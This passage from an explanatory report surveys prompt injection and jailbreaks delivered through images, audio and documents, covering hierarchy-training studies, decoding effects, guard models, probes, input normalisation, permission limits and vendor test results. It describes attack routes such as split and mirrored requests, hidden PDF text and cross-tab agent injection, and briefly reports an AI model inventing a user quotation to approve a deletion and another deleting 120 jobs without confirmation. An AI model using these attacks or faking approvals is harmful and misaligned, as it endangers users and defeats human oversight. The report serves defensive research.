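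D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found a similar overlap by another route. They recorded a model's internal state, a long list of numbers, for many typed prompts, and subtracted the average for accepted prompts from the average for refused ones:

$$d=\bar h_{\text{refused}}-\bar h_{\text{accepted}}$$

Strengthening the part of the state along $d$ made three models refuse harmful images more often than harmless ones at most layers, even though $d$ was calculated without any images. However, images of any kind tended to push the state towards refusal. At one layer of Gemma 3, the change made the model refuse 96.4% of harmless images. Subtracting the average state for plain coloured pictures removed much of this effect.

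Some models show the same bias without any such intervention. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that just attaching an image made several models refuse borderline requests 23 to 51 percentage points more often, while three of seven open models showed no such increase. An attack sent as an image may therefore fail because the model is generally cautious about attachments, rather than because it has learned a rule about the instruction.

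Results for speech are less encouraging and harder to interpret. Most of the audio models tested in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) were less safe with spoken requests than with typed ones. With spoken requests, SALMONN 7B failed to refuse 67 percentage points more often but gave unsafe answers only 4.5 points more often, so many of its extra answers were probably useless to an attacker.

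The design of the audio encoder also seems to matter. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning the model AF3 on harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from 7.7% to 20.2%, while fine-tuning it on transcripts of the same recordings lowered the rate to 2.1%. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the transcripts generally weakened safety more than the recordings did.

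All of this work concerns refusing harmful content. A model can recognize a request for help with a bomb by its meaning, because the request is harmful whoever makes it. To rank instructions, a model has to keep track of where they came from, because "Forward these emails" is an ordinary request from the user but an attack if it comes from a stranger. Training on text could therefore carry over to images for refusing harmful content but not for ranking instructions.

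### Training on conflicts in text and in pictures

In *Seeing Through Conflicts*, Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026) tested hierarchy training directly. They started with 7,192 text examples, each with a system message that set a simple constraint, such as answering in exactly three paragraphs. The user's request conflicted with the constraint in half of the examples and was compatible with it in the rest. A small program could check each answer, so the training needed no human or AI judge.

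They then made a second version of the data in which each user request was an image of black text in a clear font. The system message was still text, and the conflict and the checking program stayed the same. A third version of the same size took half its examples from each of the other two. Any difference between the three trained models should therefore come from the form of the requests.

The researchers trained two open models that write out their reasoning before answering, Qwen3-VL 4B and 8B (the numbers give their size in billions of parameters). They used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, here four, and the program gives each a reward $r_i$. Training makes an answer more or less likely according to

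$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

An answer passes by doing what the user asked in a compatible example, or by keeping to the system message in a conflicting one. A passing answer gets a reward of 1 and a failing answer gets 0. If two of the four answers to a prompt pass, these rewards become +1 for the passing answers and −1 for the failing ones. If all four pass or all four fail, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

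None of the training examples concerned safety, but the main tests did. The researchers gave the models harmful requests and a system message that forbade helping with them. The message also required the models to treat instructions in images as the user's and to apply the rules to the decoded meaning of anything hidden. In one test the request was plainly visible in an image, and in another it was split between the image and the text, so the model had to combine the parts to recognize the harm. GPT-5.4 mini scored each answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

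| Training | 4B, request in image | 4B, split request | 8B, request in image | 8B, split request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None, no safety prompt | 28.0% | 29.0% | 4.2% | 13.2% |
| None, safety prompt | 13.8% | 27.0% | 0% | 11.4% |
| Text, safety prompt | 9.8% | 11.2% | 0% | 5.4% |
| Images, safety prompt | 8.5% | 7.4% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Mixed, safety prompt | 0% | 5.4% | 0% | 4.4% |

Hierarchy training on text largely carried over to images. On split requests, text training gave the 4B model almost three quarters of the improvement that mixed training did. Mixed training's advantage over text training was statistically significant, but the difference between text and image training was not. On the 8B model, text, image and mixed training did not differ significantly on split requests, and all three clearly beat the safety prompt alone.

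Conflicts between the user and the system message in the training data mattered more than the images. When Sansoterra and colleagues trained the 4B model only on image examples in which the two agreed, it resisted every request that was plainly visible in an image, but attacks with split requests still succeeded 22.6% of the time. Practice in reading and following text in images was apparently enough for the visible requests, but not for those the model had to assemble and then overrule.

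Training on images also carried over to text. On a set of typed jailbreaks, the 8B model's attack success rate fell from 31.0% with the prompt alone to 12.7% after image training and 12.9% after text training. Both kinds of training made the model refuse more harmless requests. It answered 91.2% of them with the prompt alone, 82.8% after image training and 77.6% after text training. After mixed training it answered 87.2%, but 18.9% of the jailbreaks succeeded.

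The improvement was smaller when the model operated a web browser. It completed 23.2% of harmful tasks with a safety prompt, 20.0% after text training and 18.0% after mixed training. The 8B model also completed only about 24% of the harmless tasks, so it may have failed some of the harmful ones simply because they were too hard.

These success rates leave out a lot of partial help. With the prompt alone, 11.4% of the 8B model's answers to split requests scored 5, but another 41.4% scored 4. Mixed training reduced the share that scored 4 or 5, meaning the answer was at least mostly compliant, from 52.8% to 24.4%.

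The scores also depend on an automated judge that agreed with people on 80 of 100 sampled answers. It missed 12 of the 43 answers that people considered unsafe and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 57. Repeating the test changed some results considerably. With no training or safety prompt, the 8B model's rate on split requests was 13.2% in the main test and 29 to 31% in three later runs. The rate after mixed training stayed between 4.2% and 4.8%, so the benefit of training does not depend on a single run.

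### How better decoding can increase exposure

A third test showed the harmful request in mirror writing. The attack succeeded against the 8B model 10.6% of the time with the safety prompt alone and between 15.3% and 19.3% of the time after hierarchy training. These rates are not directly comparable, because they cover only the requests that the model decoded, and it failed to decode far more of them without hierarchy training.

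| 8B model | Requests decoded, of 500 | Successful attacks | Success rate, decoded requests | Success rate, all requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No training, no safety prompt | 395 | 96 | 24.3% | 19.2% |
| No training, safety prompt | 386 | 41 | 10.6% | 8.2% |
| Text training | 482 | 85 | 17.6% | 17.0% |
| Image training | 483 | 93 | 19.3% | 18.6% |
| Mixed training | 476 | 73 | 15.3% | 14.6% |

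Counting all 500 requests widens the gap between the prompt alone and text training, from 7 percentage points to almost 9. An attacker cares about this figure, since a request that the model fails to decode gets no harmful answer. The two rates are related by

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{decoded})\times P(\text{complies}\mid\text{decoded})$$

Models that are better at decoding can read more disguised requests, and hierarchy training is supposed to make them comply with a smaller share of the requests they decode. Suppose a new model decodes 95% of mirrored requests and its predecessor decoded 20%. The new model would have to comply with decoded requests almost four fifths less often to keep the overall success rate of the attack the same. GPT-4's ability to decode Base64 had made it vulnerable in the same way.

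Decoding explains only part of the 8B result, however. If text training had raised the number of decoded requests from 386 to 482 and left the compliance rate at 10.6%, about 51 attacks would have succeeded, but 85 did. It seems more likely that training also made the model more willing to comply with some requests it could already decode than that it handled the newly decoded requests especially badly. If the original 386 requests again produced 41 successes, 44 of the 96 new ones must have succeeded, a rate of 46%.

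The scores suggest that training moved answers toward both extremes. With the prompt alone, 38 of the 8B model's answers to mirrored requests were safe refusals, 128 scored 4 or 5, and most fell in between. After mixed training, 141 were safe refusals and 243 scored 4 or 5. Sansoterra and colleagues suggest that a larger model can give more detailed harmful help if it decodes a request but doesn't apply the ranking reliably.

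They also calculated a combined score that counts a failure to decode as heavily as a successful attack. Mixed training scores 90.3 and the prompt alone scores 84.5. The score makes sense as a measure of a model's overall quality, because someone with a harmless mirrored text wants it read, but it is misleading as a measure of safety, because failing to read a harmful request does no harm.

The smaller, 4B model gives the clearest evidence that text training can fail to carry over to images. It decoded about 99% of the mirrored requests with or without text training, so decoding explains almost none of the change in results. Across all requests, text training raised the attack success rate from 21.4% to 28.8%, a statistically significant increase, while image training lowered it to 9.6% and mixed training to 8.0%. The model had learned from text to put the system message first and did so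 with split requests, but not after reversing an image.

After mixed training, the 8B model's written reasoning covered the relation between the system message and the user's request in 95.4% of the mirrored cases. In several failures, the model identified the conflict but still gave the harmful answer, much as DeepSeek did with the medical manuscripts.

### Instructions that the user did not write

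Nearly all of these tests concern harmful requests from the user, not instructions that a stranger has planted in the material. The safety prompt in this study told the models to give text in images the same authority as the user's instructions, and training rewarded them for following that text in half of the image examples. This suits a user who photographs a list of questions, but it would be wrong for a model to treat the text in a stranger's invoice the same way. The researchers did not test whether their training made such injections easier.

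The models were also small and came from one family, and their training images contained only clean text. Larger commercial models may start from a better position. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (Yeo and Kim, 2026) tested 16 models on tasks with images and system messages. When the user contradicted the system message, the open models largely stopped following it, while the best proprietary models kept following it.

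OpenAI's published training data gives little help with images. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks like those in the Qwen3-VL study, in which a system message might, for example, require the word "kiwi" in every answer. The effects of this training carried over widely within text. The model resisted 100% of the prompt injections in OpenAI's own collection, up from 44%, although on a public test its rate rose only from 88% to 91%. Paid testers who could keep revising their attacks succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%.

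None of the training tasks that Guo and colleagues describe uses images, audio or files, though OpenAI may train its released models on other data as well. Academic training sets have a similar gap. For instance, the one in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) consists of English text and covers only conflicts between the system message and the user.

*SecPO* (2026) provides the best evidence that training on text can stop a model from following a stranger's instruction in an image. It used only text to train Qwen3.6-27B to resist injections, then attacked the model with the automated search from *Repeat-After-Me*. The search never succeeded against the trained model on any of the three attack goals, but it succeeded on 77 to 100% of tasks against the original model and one trained with an older method, Meta-SecAlign. The new training lowered accuracy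 on ordinary questions about documents only slightly, from 96.0% to 95.2%.

This test of third-party instructions is much harder than any in the Qwen3-VL study, and the result is much better. It shows that a model can resist instructions in images even when its training data contains no images. But it covers only one model and one method of attack, in which the instruction is written text that the model can read. Meta-SecAlign's failure also shows that training against injections does not automatically protect against injections in images. That method may have failed because of the images, or because the search was too strong for it in any form.

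A low success rate for instructions in images can also have a cause other than the instruction hierarchy. Models learn to follow instructions mainly from typed ones, so they may be less likely to follow those in images. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models two conflicting instructions at once, one typed and one in an image, such as to reply with "HELLO" and to reply with "GOODBYE". Each model followed nearly all the instructions in images when there was no competing text, but when the two conflicted, the models followed the typed one between 2 and 300 times as often. Neither instruction had a higher rank, so the instruction hierarchy doesn't explain this preference for text.

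Models' tendency to follow typed injections more often than the same injections in images appears to come from training. Researchers compared four open models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions. For Qwen3.5-9B, tuning raised the success rate of typed injections from 2.4% to 69.0%, but raised the rate for the same injections in images only from 0% to 4.8%.

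Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on images containing only harmless instructions. The success rate of injections in images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points across the three models. The researchers expect the same when developers train models to operate a computer by looking at its screen, because these models must learn to act on what they read there.

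## Defences for input that is not plain text

Training a model on conflicts in images, as Sansoterra and colleagues did, makes it obey the wrong instruction less often but does not eliminate the problem, so developers put further defences around the model. These matter most for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says browser agents are especially exposed because any web page, advertisement or embedded document can carry an instruction, and because an agent that follows one can fill in forms, click buttons or download files.

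### Transcribing images and sound for a text filter

The simplest defence runs OCR on each picture and speech recognition on each recording, then passes the words to a filter made for typed text. Email filters were already using this approach in 2006. It works fairly well on clear print, such as the signs in the smart-glasses test.

The filter can check only the text that transcription recovers. OCR failed to read disguised letters in the experiments of 2006 and 2007, and it may now miss pale text that Gemini can read. Attacks that make small changes to pixels or to a sound wave contain no words to transcribe. Even a perfect transcript can be hard to classify, because "send the figures to the address below" is routine in one email and an attack in another.

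If the system gives the model the original picture as well as the OCR transcript, an attacker can get past the defence with text that the model can read and the OCR can't. Passing on only the transcript prevents this, but, as with recordings, the model then loses everything that isn't words.

Transcription also turns an instruction in an image into typed text, which some models follow far more readily. A system that transcribes images should therefore label the transcript as coming from an outside source, and the model must be trained to give instructions from such sources low priority.

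### Guard models that take images or sound directly

A guard model can inspect the picture or recording itself. It receives the file, sometimes with the user's request, and returns a verdict. The system then blocks the file, removes part of it or warns the main model. Sansoterra and colleagues list Llama Guard 3 Vision, LlavaGuard and GuardReasoner-VL as guard models for images. These check for unsafe content rather than injections. An instruction to forward last month's messages contains nothing violent or illegal, and is harmful only because a stranger wrote it. To recognize that, a guard model needs the user's request and the source of the file.

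Anthropic uses detectors it calls probes to inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and to flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. It tested them for Claude Fable 5.1's system card, a report on the model's safety tests published in September 2026. Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan, had 200 attempts at each scenario. The agent worked mostly with text in the coding scenarios, and in the computer-use scenarios it operated a graphical interface, which usually means working from screenshots.

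The table shows the share of otherwise successful attacks that the probes prevented. It covers every case in which at least 2% of computer-use attempts succeeded without the probes. Extended thinking means the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

| Model | Coding, older attacker | Coding, stronger attacker | Computer use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5, extended thinking | 75% | 61% | 23% |
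| Claude Opus 5, no extended thinking | 88% | 80% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, extended thinking | 70% | 19% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no extended thinking | none | 7% | 79% |

For Fable 5 and Opus 5, the probes stopped most of the attacks that succeeded without them in coding, but few in computer use, as one would expect if they detected typed instructions better than instructions in screenshots. For Sonnet 5, however, the probes helped less in coding than in computer use against the stronger attacker. The tasks and attacks also differed between the two settings, and there were only 14 computer-use scenarios, so we can't tell from these results whether the probes are weaker on images.

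A guard's success against small changes to pixels or sound probably depends on its encoder. If the guard uses a different encoder from the main model, the changes may not affect it, so that it treats the picture as an ordinary photograph. If it uses the same encoder, it has a better chance of detecting the changes, but an attacker who has a copy can adjust the picture until it fools both.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

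Text filters and guard models both have to pick out the attacks from everything else, and this is much harder when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 images a day, 10 of which carry an injection. Its detector catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless images. These numbers are invented, and the detector is better than most of those described so far. The chance that a flagged image really carries an injection is

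$$P(\text{injection}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.99\times 10}{0.99\times 10+0.01\times 999{,}990}\approx 0.001$$

The detector raises about 10,000 false alarms for 10 true ones. This ratio was less of a problem for email filters because most email was spam. The next table shows the results of applying the same detector to a million emails, 60% of them spam.

| | Images | Emails |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bad items | 10 | 600,000 |
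| Bad items flagged | about 10 | 594,000 |
| Harmless items flagged | about 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.1% | 99.3% |

A mail provider could send everything this detector flagged to the spam folder, and nearly all of it would belong there, but losing 4,000 legitimate emails would still be far too many for most users. For the images, a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each alarm would need 83 hours to check one day's alarms. The reviewer would also see about 1,000 harmless images for every real attack, and would probably start approving images without checking them carefully.

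A lower false-positive rate helps, but it has to be extremely low. At SpamAssassin's target of one in 2,500, the service would still have 400 false alarms a day. For half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to be about one in 100,000, and measuring a rate that low requires testing at least a million harmless images. The moderation model that Li and Ma's group trained on images of harmful text had a rate of 8.2%, which would produce 82,000 false alarms a day.

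Another option is to require two detectors to agree, which worked well for the near-duplicate filters of 2007. If two detectors with the rates above made unrelated mistakes, both would flag about 100 harmless images and still catch 9.8 of the 10 attacks. Their mistakes would probably be related, though, because any detector that looks for commands might wrongly flag a photographed recipe, a safety notice or a page from a software manual, which all consist of instructions.

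The service could also check fewer images. Suppose only 50,000 of the million come from strangers and reach an agent that can do something harmful, and that all 10 attacks are among them. Checking only those would reduce the false alarms to about 500 without missing any more attacks. The system would need to track where each image came from and what the agent receiving it can do.

### Removing what people would not see

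Normalising input means converting every file to a simpler standard form before the model receives it. The system treats all files alike, so it doesn't have to decide which are attacks, and it raises no alarms. For a document, it can render each page as an image and pass on only the text visible there. This deals with mismatches between a PDF's text layer and its page.

Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Classifying spam emails using agglomerative hierarchical clustering and a topic-based approach*, turned the HTML body of every email that had one into a single greyscale image and ran OCR on it. They also ran OCR on attached images and joined the results to the subject line. Spammers were still adding random text that recipients could not see, often with HTML tags. Earlier researchers had looked for such text by checking each character for an odd size or colour.

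Their best classifiers then sorted spam into 11 topics, such as fake rewards and extortion, with an accuracy of 94.6% in English and 98.5% in Spanish. All of the emails were spam, so these results don't show how well the method distinguishes spam from legitimate email. The researchers also discarded emails whose parts were in different languages, such as a Russian body with an English picture. That was reasonable in a study of topics, but attackers could easily get past a security filter that skipped such emails.

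Rendering a document as an image can remove hidden text. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a small experiment with two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page, although one contained an extra problem that only text-extraction software could find. Two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, noticed something odd about the document but solved the hidden problem anyway. They would not have received the extra problem if they had been given only the rendered page. The hidden text was harmless and contained no instruction to ignore anyone. A detector looking for hostile wording could easily miss such text because it only adds to the work the assistants believe they have to do.

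For typed text, normalising means deleting invisible characters. Emoji and Indian scripts that rely on zero-width characters normally need only one at a time between visible characters, so a system can keep single zero-width characters and delete the long runs that encode an instruction. An attacker could still place one invisible character after each visible letter of a long document, so the system would also have to check whether each invisible character is needed where it appears. Deleting metadata is simpler and usually loses little useful information, though a model asked when someone took a photograph would no longer have the date.

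Re-encoding a picture or recording means compressing it again, changing its size or sampling rate, or adding slight noise. This disturbs the tiny adjustments that attacks on pixels and sound rely on. However, an attacker who expects re-encoding can account for it when computing the adjustments and look for ones that survive. Text large enough for a person to read also survives, and written text was the more dangerous kind of injection in the tests on strong commercial models.

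Resizing an image can make hidden text easier for a model to read, as shrinking did for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A filter should therefore check the final converted copy that the model will receive. The same applies to long PDFs, because a service may switch from rendering the pages to extracting their text.

Rendering takes more computation than text extraction, and OCR makes mistakes in tables and small print. The conversion also loses useful parts of a document, such as link addresses and alternative text for pictures. It leaves every visible instruction in place, including those that people can read but seldom do because they are in small type at the bottom of a page.

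### Limiting what outside content can cause

A system can also assume that some injections will get through, and restrict what the agent may do after it has taken in outside content. It labels each piece of input with its source, and keeps the label on anything the agent produces from it, such as a summary. Before each action, the software compares the labels with a list of permissions. If $S$ is the set of sources whose content the agent has taken in, and $P(s)$ is the set of actions allowed when content from source $s$ is present, the agent may take only the actions in

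$$A=\bigcap_{s\in S}P(s)$$

Suppose an assistant working only from its user's own words may read mail, draft replies, send them and make payments, but may only read and draft when content from a stranger is present. Once it opens an emailed invoice, it can send or pay only if the user confirms the action. This restriction applies whether the invoice contains an instruction in white text, in altered pixels or in an attached recording.

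The restriction works without anyone reading the message because it depends on two facts the software already has: that the file arrived by email from outside, and which action the agent has requested. An attacker can change the form of the instruction as often as spammers changed their pictures without affecting either fact.

Email filters had rules of this kind too. Lists of blocked senders and checks on a message's route worked the same way whether the pitch was typed or in a picture. This is one reason SpamAssassin still caught most image spam after Biggio's group had disguised the pictures. But those rules were meant to identify bad senders, and spammers got around them by using infected home computers and well-known websites. A rule that restricts all outside content doesn't depend on the sender's reputation. If it exempts trusted sites, however, spammers can get around it in a similar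 way, since strangers can post comments and files on those sites.

Since 1995, web browsers have relied on the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. A page of recipes, for example, can't read the user's bank balance in the next tab. But an agent that works in both tabs with the user's access can carry information between them. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from another site. The policy still applied to websites but did not restrict the agent. To restore the protection, the developer has to apply a similar rule to the agent, for example by giving it access to one site at a time.

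Restricting an agent's permissions works best when it separates abilities that are dangerous together. Anthropic warns that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. An agent that reads strangers' web pages can't leak private files if it has no access to them or can't send anything out.

For the remaining actions, the system can ask the user to confirm. The software has to obtain this confirmation directly, because a model may invent it. While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which the model needed the user's approval for a deletion and made up a quotation from the user. Such workarounds appeared in less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and this one did not involve an injection. Anthropic recorded a milder failure in tests of Claude Opus 5 in July. A reminder had told the model to get fresh confirmation before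 deleting data, but the model treated an earlier request as sufficient and deleted 120 jobs. A lock in the software holds even if the model misinterprets an instruction to ask first.

These limits make the agent less useful. People often want an agent to act on outside content, for example by adding an invitation to the calendar or following a program's installation guide. A strict system blocks such tasks or interrupts them to ask for confirmation. Confirmations also have the base-rate problem. If 10,000 actions a day need approval and 10 of them come from an attacker, users approve about 1,000 harmless actions for every harmful one. Many will stop reading the requests, so it makes sense to reserve them for actions that are costly or hard to undo.

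Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, now runs by default in what Anthropic calls auto mode. A classifier checks the agent's requested actions and blocks potentially dangerous ones, while the probes check incoming data. The classifier interrupts the user less, but unlike a fixed rule it can misjudge an action. Anthropic argues that an attack has to get past both layers. If each layer missed a tenth of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would miss only a hundredth.

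Restricting a model's actions does not prevent false answers. The prompts hidden in scientific papers needed no tool, since the harm was a better review, and the signs photographed through smart glasses only had to make the model give the wrong directions. An attacker can also misuse an action that the rules allow. For example, if an agent has permission to pay a supplier, an attacker can get it to pay too much. Transcription, guard models and normalisation are all still useful against such attacks.

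### What developers have published

Anthropic reports injection test results separately for each environment in its system cards, and the results differ greatly. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted every attack in a coding test, according to VentureBeat. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

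The table gives the success rates per attempt that Anthropic published for Fable 5.1 in September. The safeguards were the probes alone in coding and computer use, and auto mode in the browser. Anthropic has since released a successor, whose card Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

| Environment | Where the agent meets the instruction | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---:|---:|
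| Coding, older attacker | Mostly in text | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Mostly in text | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Computer use | Mostly in screenshots | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser | In screenshots or page text | 2.64% | 0% |

Screenshots look safer than text in this test but less safe in another test from the same card. Gray Swan, with government institutes in Britain and the United States and model developers, had collected 1,804 successful attacks from public competitions. Given 15 attempts, these attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of computer-use cases, 0.3% of coding cases and none of the cases with other tools. The two tests used different attacks and tasks, so neither isolates the effect of images.

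The high coding rates also have a cause unrelated to the form of the input. When a classifier flags a request as possible hacking, Anthropic's system sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and this safeguard made injection easier. In the test with the stronger attacker, the system sent about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks came from these requests, not from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

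Results also depend on the attacker. In July, Anthropic reported that 0.56% of Shade's coding attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with extended thinking and no other safeguards. The September figure was 2.68%, which included requests handed to Opus 4.8, and the stronger version of Shade succeeded 90.93% of the time. That version had trained on the scenarios used in the test, an advantage real attackers would seldom have. Still, a low success rate mainly shows that a model resisted the attacks its developer tried.

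The same caution applies to browsers. The Decoder's coverage of the July card reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In September, 2.09% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with auto mode, but the attacks had been developed against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic had not adapted them to the newer models or to auto mode. Even 110 scenarios without a success are statistically compatible with an attack working in up to 2.7% of similar scenarios.

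In the July version of Gray Swan's collection, the chance of a success within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the larger September version, it was 1.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the lowest figure for another company's model. Opus 5's figure rose from 2.0% to 4.8% between versions, so scores from different months aren't comparable. Anthropic published these results and had an interest in them. However, it tested its own models without the probes, while other companies' models may have had their usual safeguards.

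The figures for repeated attempts also show that some scenarios are much weaker than others. One attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable and every attempt independent, 15 attempts would have succeeded in

$$1-(1-0.031)^{15}\approx 38\%$$

of cases, almost twice the measured 20.0%. The successes were evidently concentrated in certain scenarios, and an attacker who finds one of these can do much better than the average suggests.

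According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts vision under model safety and prompt injection under robustness, and the October *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also separates them. An instruction hidden in a picture falls under both headings, and good scores on each alone would not show how a model handles the combination.

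Anthropic's browser test comes close to measuring the difference between attacks delivered by image and by text. Its attacks reach the agent through either a screenshot or the page's text, but the published rates combine the two. Separate rates would be more informative, and the clearest test would deliver the same instruction by each route in the same task.
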